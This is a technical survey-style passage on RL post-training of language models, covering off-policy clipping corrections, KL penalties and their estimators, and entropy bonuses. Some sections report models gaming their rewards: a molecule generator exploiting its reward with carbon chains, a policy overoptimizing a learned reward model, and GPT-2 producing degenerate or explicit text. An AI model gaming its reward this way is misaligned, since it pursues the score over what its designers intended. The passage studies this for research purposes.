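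$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_t\big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

Suppose a good token had a probability of 0.10 when an old worker sampled it and has since risen to 0.15. Ordinary PPO computes a ratio of 1.5 and blocks any further increase. If clipping is instead centred on the latest policy, the ratio starts at 1 and the token can still contribute to the update, with a weight of 1.5. In PPO-EWMA, Hilton's version, the centre is a moving average of recent policies. PPO-EWMA used old data more efficiently than PPO and, apart from that, learned slightly faster. It also allowed the batch size to change, within limits, without affecting how training progressed.

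Wei Fu and colleagues' AReaL (2025), an asynchronous system for training reasoning models, uses the same separation and limits how old its samples may be. An experiment by Li, Zhou and Lan shows why the weight $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is necessary. They kept the sampler at its initial parameters for 40 training steps and ran PPO without this weight, using the latest policy as the centre. Test accuracy fell to zero. Clipping still limited the change within each batch, but nothing corrected for the growing difference between the trained policy and the sampler.

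### Dropping tokens or whole responses

Li, Liu and colleagues argue that corrections to single tokens can't restore TRPO's guarantee that an update won't make the policy worse. The guarantee depends on the largest divergence between the sampler and the trained policy at any position. Removing a token from the loss leaves both policies as they were, and the token is still part of the prefix for everything after it. They conclude that if any position exceeds the limit, training should discard the entire response. Their method, Trust Region Masking, compares the full next-token distributions at every position and keeps a response only if

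$$\max_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{infer}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\le\delta.$$

Dropping responses, like dropping tokens, doesn't bring the two policies closer, as the researchers acknowledge. Their main guarantee requires the divergence to be below δ in every context the model could reach, and if that is true, the method has nothing to discard. They therefore recommend the method on practical grounds, to remove the noisiest updates and to check, from the share of accepted responses, whether the condition plausibly holds.

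For 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001, the new bounds reduce the possible error in the estimated improvement from 1,677 to between 4 and 8, which is still more than the largest possible reward of 1. The experiments used a KL limit (δ) of 0.05, which is 500 times looser.

In those experiments, Qwen3-8B trained stably with Trust Region Masking and became unstable with PPO clipping. Neither a limit of 0.1 on the largest divergence nor a limit of 0.002 on the average worked alone, but the two together did. In the VeXact experiments, combining TIS with dropping whole responses came closest to the mismatch-free run. Yu's comparison used a rule based on the product of the weights instead of the largest divergence, and dropping responses did no better than dropping tokens on any of the three models, so the case for dropping whole responses is unsettled.

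Dropping whole responses also removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token had a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token responses would be kept, but only 37% of 10,000-token responses.

### How old the samples may be

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on samples of different ages. Older samples led to more clipping, less stable training and sometimes sudden collapse. The researchers also noticed that tokens with negative advantages dominated the loss, partly because the model wrote longer responses to hard questions.

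BAPO adjusts the clipping limits to correct this imbalance. Each update starts with limits of 0.6 and 1.2 on the ratio. If tokens with positive advantages make up less than 40% of the loss, BAPO raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05, to at most 3. If that isn't enough, it raises the lower limit in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9, so that fewer tokens from wrong answers contribute. BAPO beat GRPO and Clip-Higher at every sample age tested. In the main experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO scored 87.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 84.6% for GRPO, and 80.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 78.8%. Both gains are small, equivalent to less than one problem out of 30.

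BAPO treats old samples as a problem of balance. Li, Zhou and Lan studied how the lag between the sampling policy and the trained policy develops, and compared it with the error from an 8-bit sampler. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines numbers to reach a target. Training on fresh samples gave a test accuracy of 46.5% after 40 steps, averaged over three runs.

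| Correction | 8-bit sampler, % | Sampler with initial weights, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centering, which Martin Marek and Max Ryabinin proposed for this problem in 2026, repairs a step in the proof that baselines add no bias. The average gradient of the log-probability is no longer zero when another policy $q$ does the sampling:

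$$\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

When the sampling policy differs from the trained policy, even an advantage that is the same for every possible next token changes the trained policy, pulling it towards the sampling policy if positive and pushing it away if negative. Score centering removes this effect by subtracting the average score (the gradient of the token's log-probability) under the sampling policy.

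Weighting by the ratio was enough for the 8-bit sampler, whose error stayed about the same size throughout training. The error from old weights grows, because a biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. Weighting by the ratio interrupts this feedback only while the weights remain fairly even. Li, Zhou and Lan measure evenness by the effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}_q[\rho^2]$, the share of the batch that still provides useful information. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this share fell below one half at step 11, after which the TIS runs moved away from those trained on fresh samples.

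This suggests copying the new weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. Together with clipping and centering, this rule prevented collapse in the 40-step runs. No fixed number of steps between copies would work for every model, because the lag depends on how far each update moves the policy. Song and colleagues (2026), cited by Li, Zhou and Lan, found that asynchronous GRPO became unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps between synchronizations reached a roughly constant value. Doubling the learning rate would therefore roughly halve the number of steps between synchronizations at which training becomes unstable.

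## The KL penalty

Clipping and importance weights compare the policy in training with the policy that produced the data. A KL penalty can make the same comparison, as it did in the 2017 PPO paper. In language-model training, however, the term usually means a penalty on the distance from a reference model that stays frozen for the whole run. This penalty comes from work on generating melodies, not from work on simulated robots.

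### The last policy or a fixed one

PPO's version of the penalty is part of the objective for a single update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t\hat A_t-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

After each update, β doubles if the average divergence was more than 1.5 times the target, and halves if it was less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, β stays the same if the divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the results were not very sensitive to them. The starting value of β hardly matters either, because the rule corrects it quickly. On the MuJoCo tasks, a target of 0.01 gave the best average score, and targets of 0.003 and 0.03 scored only 0.06 and 0.03 lower.

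This penalty limits how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it moves over the whole of training. Suppose every update shifts the mean of a torque by 0.14 standard deviations in the same direction, a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats from the previous policy. After 100 updates, the mean has moved by 14 standard deviations, and the divergence from the first policy is about 100 nats. That is fine for a robot policy that started with random weights, but a language model that drifted as far might no longer write grammatical sentences.

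The reference penalty instead measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and it reverses the order of the two distributions. It uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, an average over text generated by the current policy.

### Melodies and molecules

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) built on KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward minus its policy's divergence from a prior policy. Earlier methods had used the previous iteration's policy or a uniform distribution over actions as the prior, but *Sequence Tutor* used a network pretrained on data. Earlier work on text had also started with pretrained networks, but nothing prevented reinforcement learning from overwriting what they had learned.

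The network was a small recurrent model that had learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to passages that repeated one note excessively. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. A frozen copy of the network supplied the original probability $p(a\mid s)$ of each note. The full reward for a note was

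$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c}+\log p(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $c$ sets the weight of the music rules. The last two terms average to minus the KL divergence. The final term rewards entropy, and without it the best policy would always play the same note in the same situation.

The researchers trained three variants with forms of Q-learning, two of which included the entropy term. Excessive repetition almost vanished in all three, and the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 6% to about 70% or more. They also trained a network on the music rules alone. The original network gave the rules-only network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of 0.026. This is about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions, so the rules-only network had lost what was learned from real songs. Listeners preferred the melodies of all three variants to those of the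 original network. The reported comparisons don't include the rules-only network, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed to the listeners' enjoyment.

A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, showed a limit of the method. The network learned to exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon. Carbon was already very likely under the original network, so staying close to that network did little to discourage the chains, and the researchers had to add further penalties by hand. The final version wrote valid molecules more often than the original network (35.8% compared with 30.3%), but they were simpler, and their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

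### The penalty in the GPT-2 experiments

Ziegler and colleagues credit Jaques for the idea. In their 2019 experiments with GPT-2, PPO maximized

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and ρ is the original language model. They gave three reasons for the extra term. It acts as an entropy bonus. It keeps the policy's text within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks it is also part of the definition of the task, because labelers judged only the style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

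For summaries, β was fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. With a fixed β, however, runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, and let a controller adjust β:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

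If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β needs about 35 batches to double, whereas PPO's rule can double it after one. The slower pace suits a divergence that builds up over a run of about 2,000 batches. A target of 6 nats for a 24-token continuation allows an average of 0.25 nats per token.

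When the researchers trained the smaller GPT-2 model on a sentiment classifier's score without the penalty, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an ordinary entropy bonus led to similar gibberish. An entropy bonus favours spreading probability over many tokens, regardless of which ones, while the KL penalty favours tokens that are likely under the original model.

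In one accident, the KL penalty preserved the model's fluency but did not protect against a wrong goal. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, but the same bug affected the penalty's sign too, and training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to respond to any prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

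### The policy that the penalty makes optimal

For one prompt, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big].$$

Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective leaves

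$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer (reward 1) with probability 0.1 and a wrong one (reward 0) with probability 0.9. With β = 0.5, the correct answer's weight becomes $0.1\,e^{2}\approx0.74$, and its optimal probability is $0.74/(0.74+0.9)\approx45\%$. With β = 0.1, the optimal probability is 99.96%. At any β, two responses with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities, and a response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

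Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence that a response is good, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the network whose distribution is closest to a posterior that one can't compute directly. Discarding bad samples from the reference model is another way to approximate the same kind of posterior, so this view separates what the model should do from how to get it to do so.

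Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, if one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy writes that response every time. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it doesn't depend on flaws in the reward. Even a reward that matched human preferences perfectly would produce a chatbot with a single reply, which nobody would want. They conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for language models, both because of this collapse and because a method called generative distributional control gets comparable results by minimizing a different divergence, one that has no equivalent as a reward.

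The first half of this argument weakens when many responses share the top reward. If every correct solution earns 1, a policy that writes a thousand different correct solutions earns as much as one that always writes the same correct solution. Maximizing the reward then permits collapse but doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account also gives little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it doesn't explain an observation by Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2022) that reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

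### Too much optimization

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured in 2022 how far a policy can move from the reference policy before a learned reward stops being a reliable measure of quality. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As a policy trained against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The gold score followed a curve of the form $d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. Larger reward models and more training comparisons made the decline less severe.

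In that study, the penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't measurably raise the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled that of stopping training earlier. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Later work found that the choice of reference model matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference model. If each stage reaches the optimum, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$ after the first stage, up to normalization. The second stage multiplies this by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, giving $\rho\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $i$ stages, the policy is the same as if it had been trained with a penalty of $\beta/i$ against the original model.

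In the experiments, keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on clearly beat a fixed β but did not match the resets, although the two methods might be expected to give the same result. Lowering β from the beginning also did worse than resets. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had proved reliable in the previous stage, whereas a weaker pull towards the original model does not. Resets worked better when each stage lasted longer.

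### Three estimates of one divergence

Computing the KL divergence between two language models exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Training programs estimate it from the sampled tokens instead. Write $\ell=\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$ for a sampled token $a$. The usual estimates are

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=\ell+e^{-\ell}-1.$$

The first estimator follows directly from the definition. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, a post on his website, Schulman (2020) explains why he had used the second in various programs and how to remove its bias while keeping its low variance. The third estimator does this. The term $e^{-\ell}$ is the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which averages 1 over samples from π, so adding $e^{-\ell}-1$ to the first estimator leaves its average unchanged.

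If the policy gives two tokens, A and B, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the true KL divergence is $0.9\ln1.8+0.1\ln0.2\approx0.368$.

| | Value if A | Value if B | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

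The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right and that of $k_2$ is too low. A single $k_1$ value can be negative, even though a KL divergence never is. $k_3$ is never negative and is usually less noisy than $k_1$, but this reduction in noise depends on the two models being close. If the policy were at 0.55 and 0.45, the standard deviation of $k_3$ would be about 150 times smaller than that of $k_1$. At 0.9 and 0.1, it is slightly larger (0.67 compared with 0.66). *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces the value for the sampled token with the exact average over the vocabulary at that position. At 0.9 and 0.1, it would return 0.368 every time.

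### A right value with a wrong gradient

The last two columns of the table give the average gradient with respect to the difference between the logits of A and B. The gradient of the true divergence is 0.198, and gradient descent on it moves the policy back towards an even split. A program can either subtract the estimate's value from the reward, as Ziegler's did, or add the estimate's formula to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with $k_3$.

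These are not equivalent because the policy affects the average in two ways. It determines the value of the estimate for each token, and it determines how often each token occurs. For any estimate $\hat k$,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\hat k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, because the software treats the sampled tokens as fixed when it differentiates, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. For $k_1$, the first term is zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, so $k_1$ works in the reward but has no average effect in the loss. For $k_2$, the first term equals the true gradient of the divergence, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate.

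For $k_3$, the first term is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two distributions swapped. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this a bug, since the pull towards the reference comes entirely from a term added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by 2 would leave the KL estimate unbiased but double the strength of the penalty.

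The swapped divergence leads to a different optimal policy, $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, where the reference model is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 should be right 99.96% of the time. Using $k_3$ in the loss lowers this to 91%. At β = 0.5, it instead raises the figure from 45% to 59%.

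Placing $k_3$ in the reward is worse. In the two-token example, it gives the gradient the wrong sign. The policy already uses token B too little, but B gets the larger penalty, 2.391, so training makes it even rarer.

A loss that treats each position separately also ignores that a token can lead to later passages where the policy and the reference model differ a lot. The correct gradient weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, as an ordinary return sums later rewards. A penalty in the reward can include these later effects automatically, but one in the loss usually omits them.

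### How much the errors mattered

Tang and Munos compared the gradients on Llama 3 models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced about the same reward at each level of divergence. The policy stayed close to the reference, where the two orders of the divergence are nearly equal. Differentiating $k_1$ gave the least reward for a given divergence, as expected, because its gradient averages to zero. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them, so the two policies started far apart. Here $k_3$ made little progress, the correct token-level gradient did better, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens did best.

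Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using fresh samples and a leave-one-out baseline.

| Estimate and place | Unbiased gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | yes | stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | no | unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | no | collapsed |
| $k_3$ in the loss | no | stable |

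With $k_1$ in the loss, Qwen became unstable at β = 0.1 and 1, and Llama at every value tested except 0.1. The term averages zero but still adds noise, which grows with β. The wrong sign in the two-token example may explain why $k_3$ collapsed in the reward. Of the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward produced models that did better on mathematics and on physics, chemistry and biology questions that were not part of the training.

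The estimates also behave differently when applied to a whole response. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested them on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing from left to right. Training was stable only with $k_2$. Training with $k_3$ produced sudden spikes in the gradient, as its exponential term would suggest. If a whole response has $\ell=-10$, then $e^{-\ell}$ is about 22,000, whereas $k_2$ is 50.

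The simplest correction is to put $k_1$ in the reward, as RLHF programs did before GRPO. Another, which requires fresh samples, is to put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, so that the two terms add up to the true gradient ($0.400-0.202=0.198$ in the example). Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) get the same sum at each token by multiplying $k_3$ in the loss by the probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. The ratio equals 1 at the first step, but its gradient supplies the missing term. The ratio also corrects for somewhat older samples. DeepSeek adopted this correction in V3.2, released in December 2025. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$, which gives an unbiased value and an unbiased token-level gradient if the samples are fresh. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) draws the same conclusions about all three estimates.

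### Dropping the reference or moving it

By the time researchers had worked out these gradients, many reasoning recipes had dropped the penalty. DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Dr. GRPO all trained without it in 2025. Their main argument is that the penalty discouraged text that a learned reward model couldn't score reliably, and a program that checks answers doesn't need that protection. DAPO adds that training for long reasoning moves the policy far from its starting point, so keeping it close serves no purpose. Dropping the penalty also removes the reference model, a large network, from memory.

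The results show that the penalty isn't necessary for strong performance. Without it, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero both scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than DeepSeek's run from the same base model. But their recipes differed from DeepSeek's in many other ways, so comparing the scores reveals little about the penalty's effect.

Checking answers removes only one of Ziegler's three reasons for the penalty. A checker rewards neither variety nor readable reasoning. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from Nvidia for unusually long training runs, kept the penalty mainly to preserve variety by slowing the loss of entropy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes the same approach, reports that the penalty did this more effectively and stably than DAPO's techniques or a changed sampling temperature. It also credits the penalty with preventing the model from overfitting to spurious rewards, which a checker can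 produce too. The disagreement over the penalty may come partly from the starting models. ProRL began with a model that already wrote coherent chains of reasoning, so there was more to preserve than in the base models used by DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes how keeping the penalty with a fixed reference model stalls long runs after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated divergence dominates the objective. ProRL therefore periodically resets the reference model to a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's running averages.

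In principle, a policy can learn to answer correctly without diverging far from the reference. Suppose the reference solves a problem with probability $p$. A policy that always solves it, and otherwise writes as the reference would, has a divergence of $-\ln p$, or about 3 nats for $p=5\%$. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, while the reward rises by 0.95. Real training also changes the style and length of responses and makes the policy favour some correct solutions over others, which adds to the divergence.

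When the reference model is repeatedly reset, the penalty no longer ties the policy to the pretrained model. The more frequent the resets, the more the penalty resembles a limit on each update, which was its original role in PPO. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses the penalty in place of clipping in an algorithm called PPO-NoClip. Each stage starts from the latest policy, which serves as both the sampler and the reference, and takes several gradient steps with the KL penalty. Under the paper's assumptions, a strong enough penalty keeps the probability ratios within constant bounds throughout the stage, and the final policy comes within any chosen distance of the best achievable reward, with high probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces sudden resets with a reference that follows a moving average of the policy.

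A penalty can also help when the model trains on old samples, as in asynchronous training. Shah and colleagues found that it helped stabilize this kind of training, even though none of the KL estimates they tested has an unbiased gradient in that setting. The right strength may depend on the subject. DeepSeek notes in its V3.2 report that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, while other domains benefit from a stronger one.

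The errors in the gradient make all of this evidence harder to interpret. GRPO's penalty used $k_3$ in the loss, so if a recipe improved when its developers removed the penalty, it may have improved because they removed that particular gradient rather than because they removed the tie to the reference. Tang and Munos found that the error hardly mattered while the policy stayed close to the reference. They expected it to matter most in long reasoning runs, which are the subject of the dispute, but they did not test these.

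## The entropy bonus in control and in language models

The policy gradient learns only from actions that the policy samples. Once a policy has put nearly all its probability on one action, it rarely tries anything else and may never find something better. An entropy bonus works against this by adding the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient β, to the training objective. For a policy with one logit $z_k$ per action, the gradient of the entropy is

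$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-\pi(k\mid s)\,\big(\log\pi(k\mid s)+H\big).$$

An entropy bonus raises the logit of every action whose probability is below $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy, and lowers the others. If two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats, and a bonus with coefficient β pushes their logits together with a gradient of magnitude 0.198β on each. With β = 0.01, that is about 0.002, while a sampled action with an advantage of 1 contributes at least 0.1. But advantages change sign from sample to sample, so their contributions partly cancel, whereas the bonus always pushes towards an even split.

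### From function optimization to Atari

Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used variants of REINFORCE to search for the optima of several mathematical functions. The algorithm proposed a point and received the function's value there as its reward, with no states involved. A variant that also maximized entropy did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks.

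The bonus became widely known through A3C, the asynchronous form of the A2C algorithm that Christiano's team later used on Atari. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on a poor deterministic strategy. They set β to 0.01 for all Atari games and for a car-racing simulator. Atari games have at most 18 joystick actions, so the entropy can't exceed 2.9 nats and the bonus can't exceed 0.029 per step.

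Policy-gradient methods need something like an entropy bonus more than Q-learning does, because they explore only through the randomness of the policy. A Q-learning agent can take a random action some of the time, regardless of the values its network estimates.

### Gaussian policies and the robots

PPO's full objective includes an entropy bonus. Schulman and colleagues used it with a coefficient of 0.01 on Atari, but left it out of the comparison on seven MuJoCo robot tasks that established clipping.

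They don't explain the choice, but the shape of the policy suggests a reason. The entropy of a Gaussian distribution over one torque is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which depends on the standard deviation σ and not on the mean. The policy can therefore learn which torque is best by moving the mean, without changing its entropy. A policy over joystick moves or tokens can't do this, because any preference for one action over the others lowers the entropy.

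Training can still shrink σ if torques near the mean keep working better than torques far from it. The PPO paper's humanoid experiments, which ran in a different simulator, used a schedule for σ instead of learning it. The logarithm of σ went from −0.7 to −1.6 over training, so σ fell from about 0.50 to 0.20.

Some robot experiments did use an entropy bonus. Mnih and colleagues applied one on MuJoCo with a coefficient of 0.0001, a hundredth of their Atari value. Christiano and colleagues added one to TRPO with a coefficient of 0.01 on every robot task except Swimmer, where they used 0.001. TRPO normally relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring, since small updates reduce the policy's randomness slowly. That may be enough when the reward is fixed. But Christiano's reward predictor changed as new comparisons came in, and a policy that had narrowed around the behaviour the old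 predictor scored highest might not have tried the behaviour the new one scored highest.

The effect of a given entropy coefficient depends on the scale of the reward, as with the KL penalty. On Atari, Christiano's team scaled the predicted reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 and noted that they could equally have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus.

### Why entropy helped

The entropy bonus is usually said to help by encouraging exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested whether it also helps in other ways by removing sampling. Their agent started in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, where going right led to a small reward and going down led to a larger one. The grid was small enough to compute the exact gradient, so the agent could learn about the larger reward without first finding it by chance.

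Even so, about 25% of random starting policies ended up at the smaller reward. None did with an entropy bonus whose weight decreased during training.

To see why, they shifted the policy's parameters by small amounts in random directions and recomputed the objective. The objective was almost flat around the inferior solution, and no direction they sampled improved it. A valley of worse policies separated it from the better solution. With entropy added, many directions improved the objective. The valley also disappeared, leaving a smooth path, along a straight line between more random versions of the two solutions. Entropy therefore changes the shape of the objective as well as the data the agent sees.

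In their MuJoCo experiments, Ahmed and colleagues fixed σ by hand and used large batches to limit differences in gradient noise. They then tested the learned policies with σ set to zero. On Hopper and Walker, policies trained with σ above 0.1 reached high rewards sooner than those trained at 0.1. The smoother objective also allowed larger learning rates. But the benefit varied between environments, and they warn that random shifts are likely to miss important directions in larger networks. Their policies had only hundreds of parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the objective of a language model with billions.

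Entropy regularization also has some theoretical support. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021), it can speed up convergence when the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

### A coefficient that adjusts itself

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a 2018 algorithm that became a standard method for robots, adds entropy to the reward at every step. The policy therefore also learns to prefer states where it can act more randomly later, whereas A3C's bonus only makes the policy more random in the states it visits. The coefficient on SAC's entropy term, the temperature α, was hard to choose. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that the right value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves.

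The solution was to choose the entropy instead of the coefficient. SAC maximizes reward subject to the constraint that average entropy is at least a target $\bar H$, and α becomes the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Training minimizes the following loss, as given in the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\,(\log\pi(a\mid s)+\bar H)\big]=\alpha\,(H-\bar H).$$

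Its derivative with respect to α is $H-\bar H$. Gradient descent therefore lowers α when the policy's entropy $H$ is above the target $\bar H$ and raises α when it is below.

The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, as *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) describes. For a humanoid with ten torques, that is −10 nats, or −1 per torque. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval 0.37 wide has an entropy of −1 nat, so if torques run from −1 to 1, the target allows noise over roughly a fifth of each torque's range.

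This rule of thumb has no equivalent for discrete actions, whose entropy can't go below zero. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) reports that in most environments with discrete actions, no good policy meets the target SAC uses. The temperature then climbs until the policy acts almost at random. The paper proposes lowering the target gradually during training. The version of SAC that *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) treats as standard also uses a falling target.

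### The KL penalty as a substitute

Early RLHF on language models had no separate entropy bonus. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their KL penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus", and one line of algebra shows why. With ρ as the original language model,

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\rho].$$

The first term on the right is an entropy bonus with coefficient β. The second rewards text to which the original model assigns high probability. If ρ gave every token the same probability, the second term would be constant and the penalty would be a pure entropy bonus. The two-token example used for the KL estimators had a uniform reference, so its gradient was also 0.198.

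The substitution can fail in several ways:

- Some reasoning recipes, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, drop the penalty. Unless they add something else, the entropy term disappears with it.
- A small β protects little variety. Ziegler's Reddit runs used β = 0.03 and a reward model scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At the optimum, a response that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of $e^{33}$, so only responses with almost equal scores keep their relative probabilities.
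- When a recipe resets the reference model to the current policy, the penalty starts to preserve whatever entropy is left and no longer pulls the policy back to its original variety.
- GRPO's version of the penalty, with $k_3$ in the loss, follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ on fresh samples. The policy's own entropy doesn't appear in that divergence. The penalty still resists collapse, because it grows without limit as the policy abandons something the reference would write, but it does so by imitation.

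### One percent of a token's probability

Going back to a plain bonus is risky because of the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and training moves 1% of its probability evenly onto 50,000 others. The entropy rises from zero to

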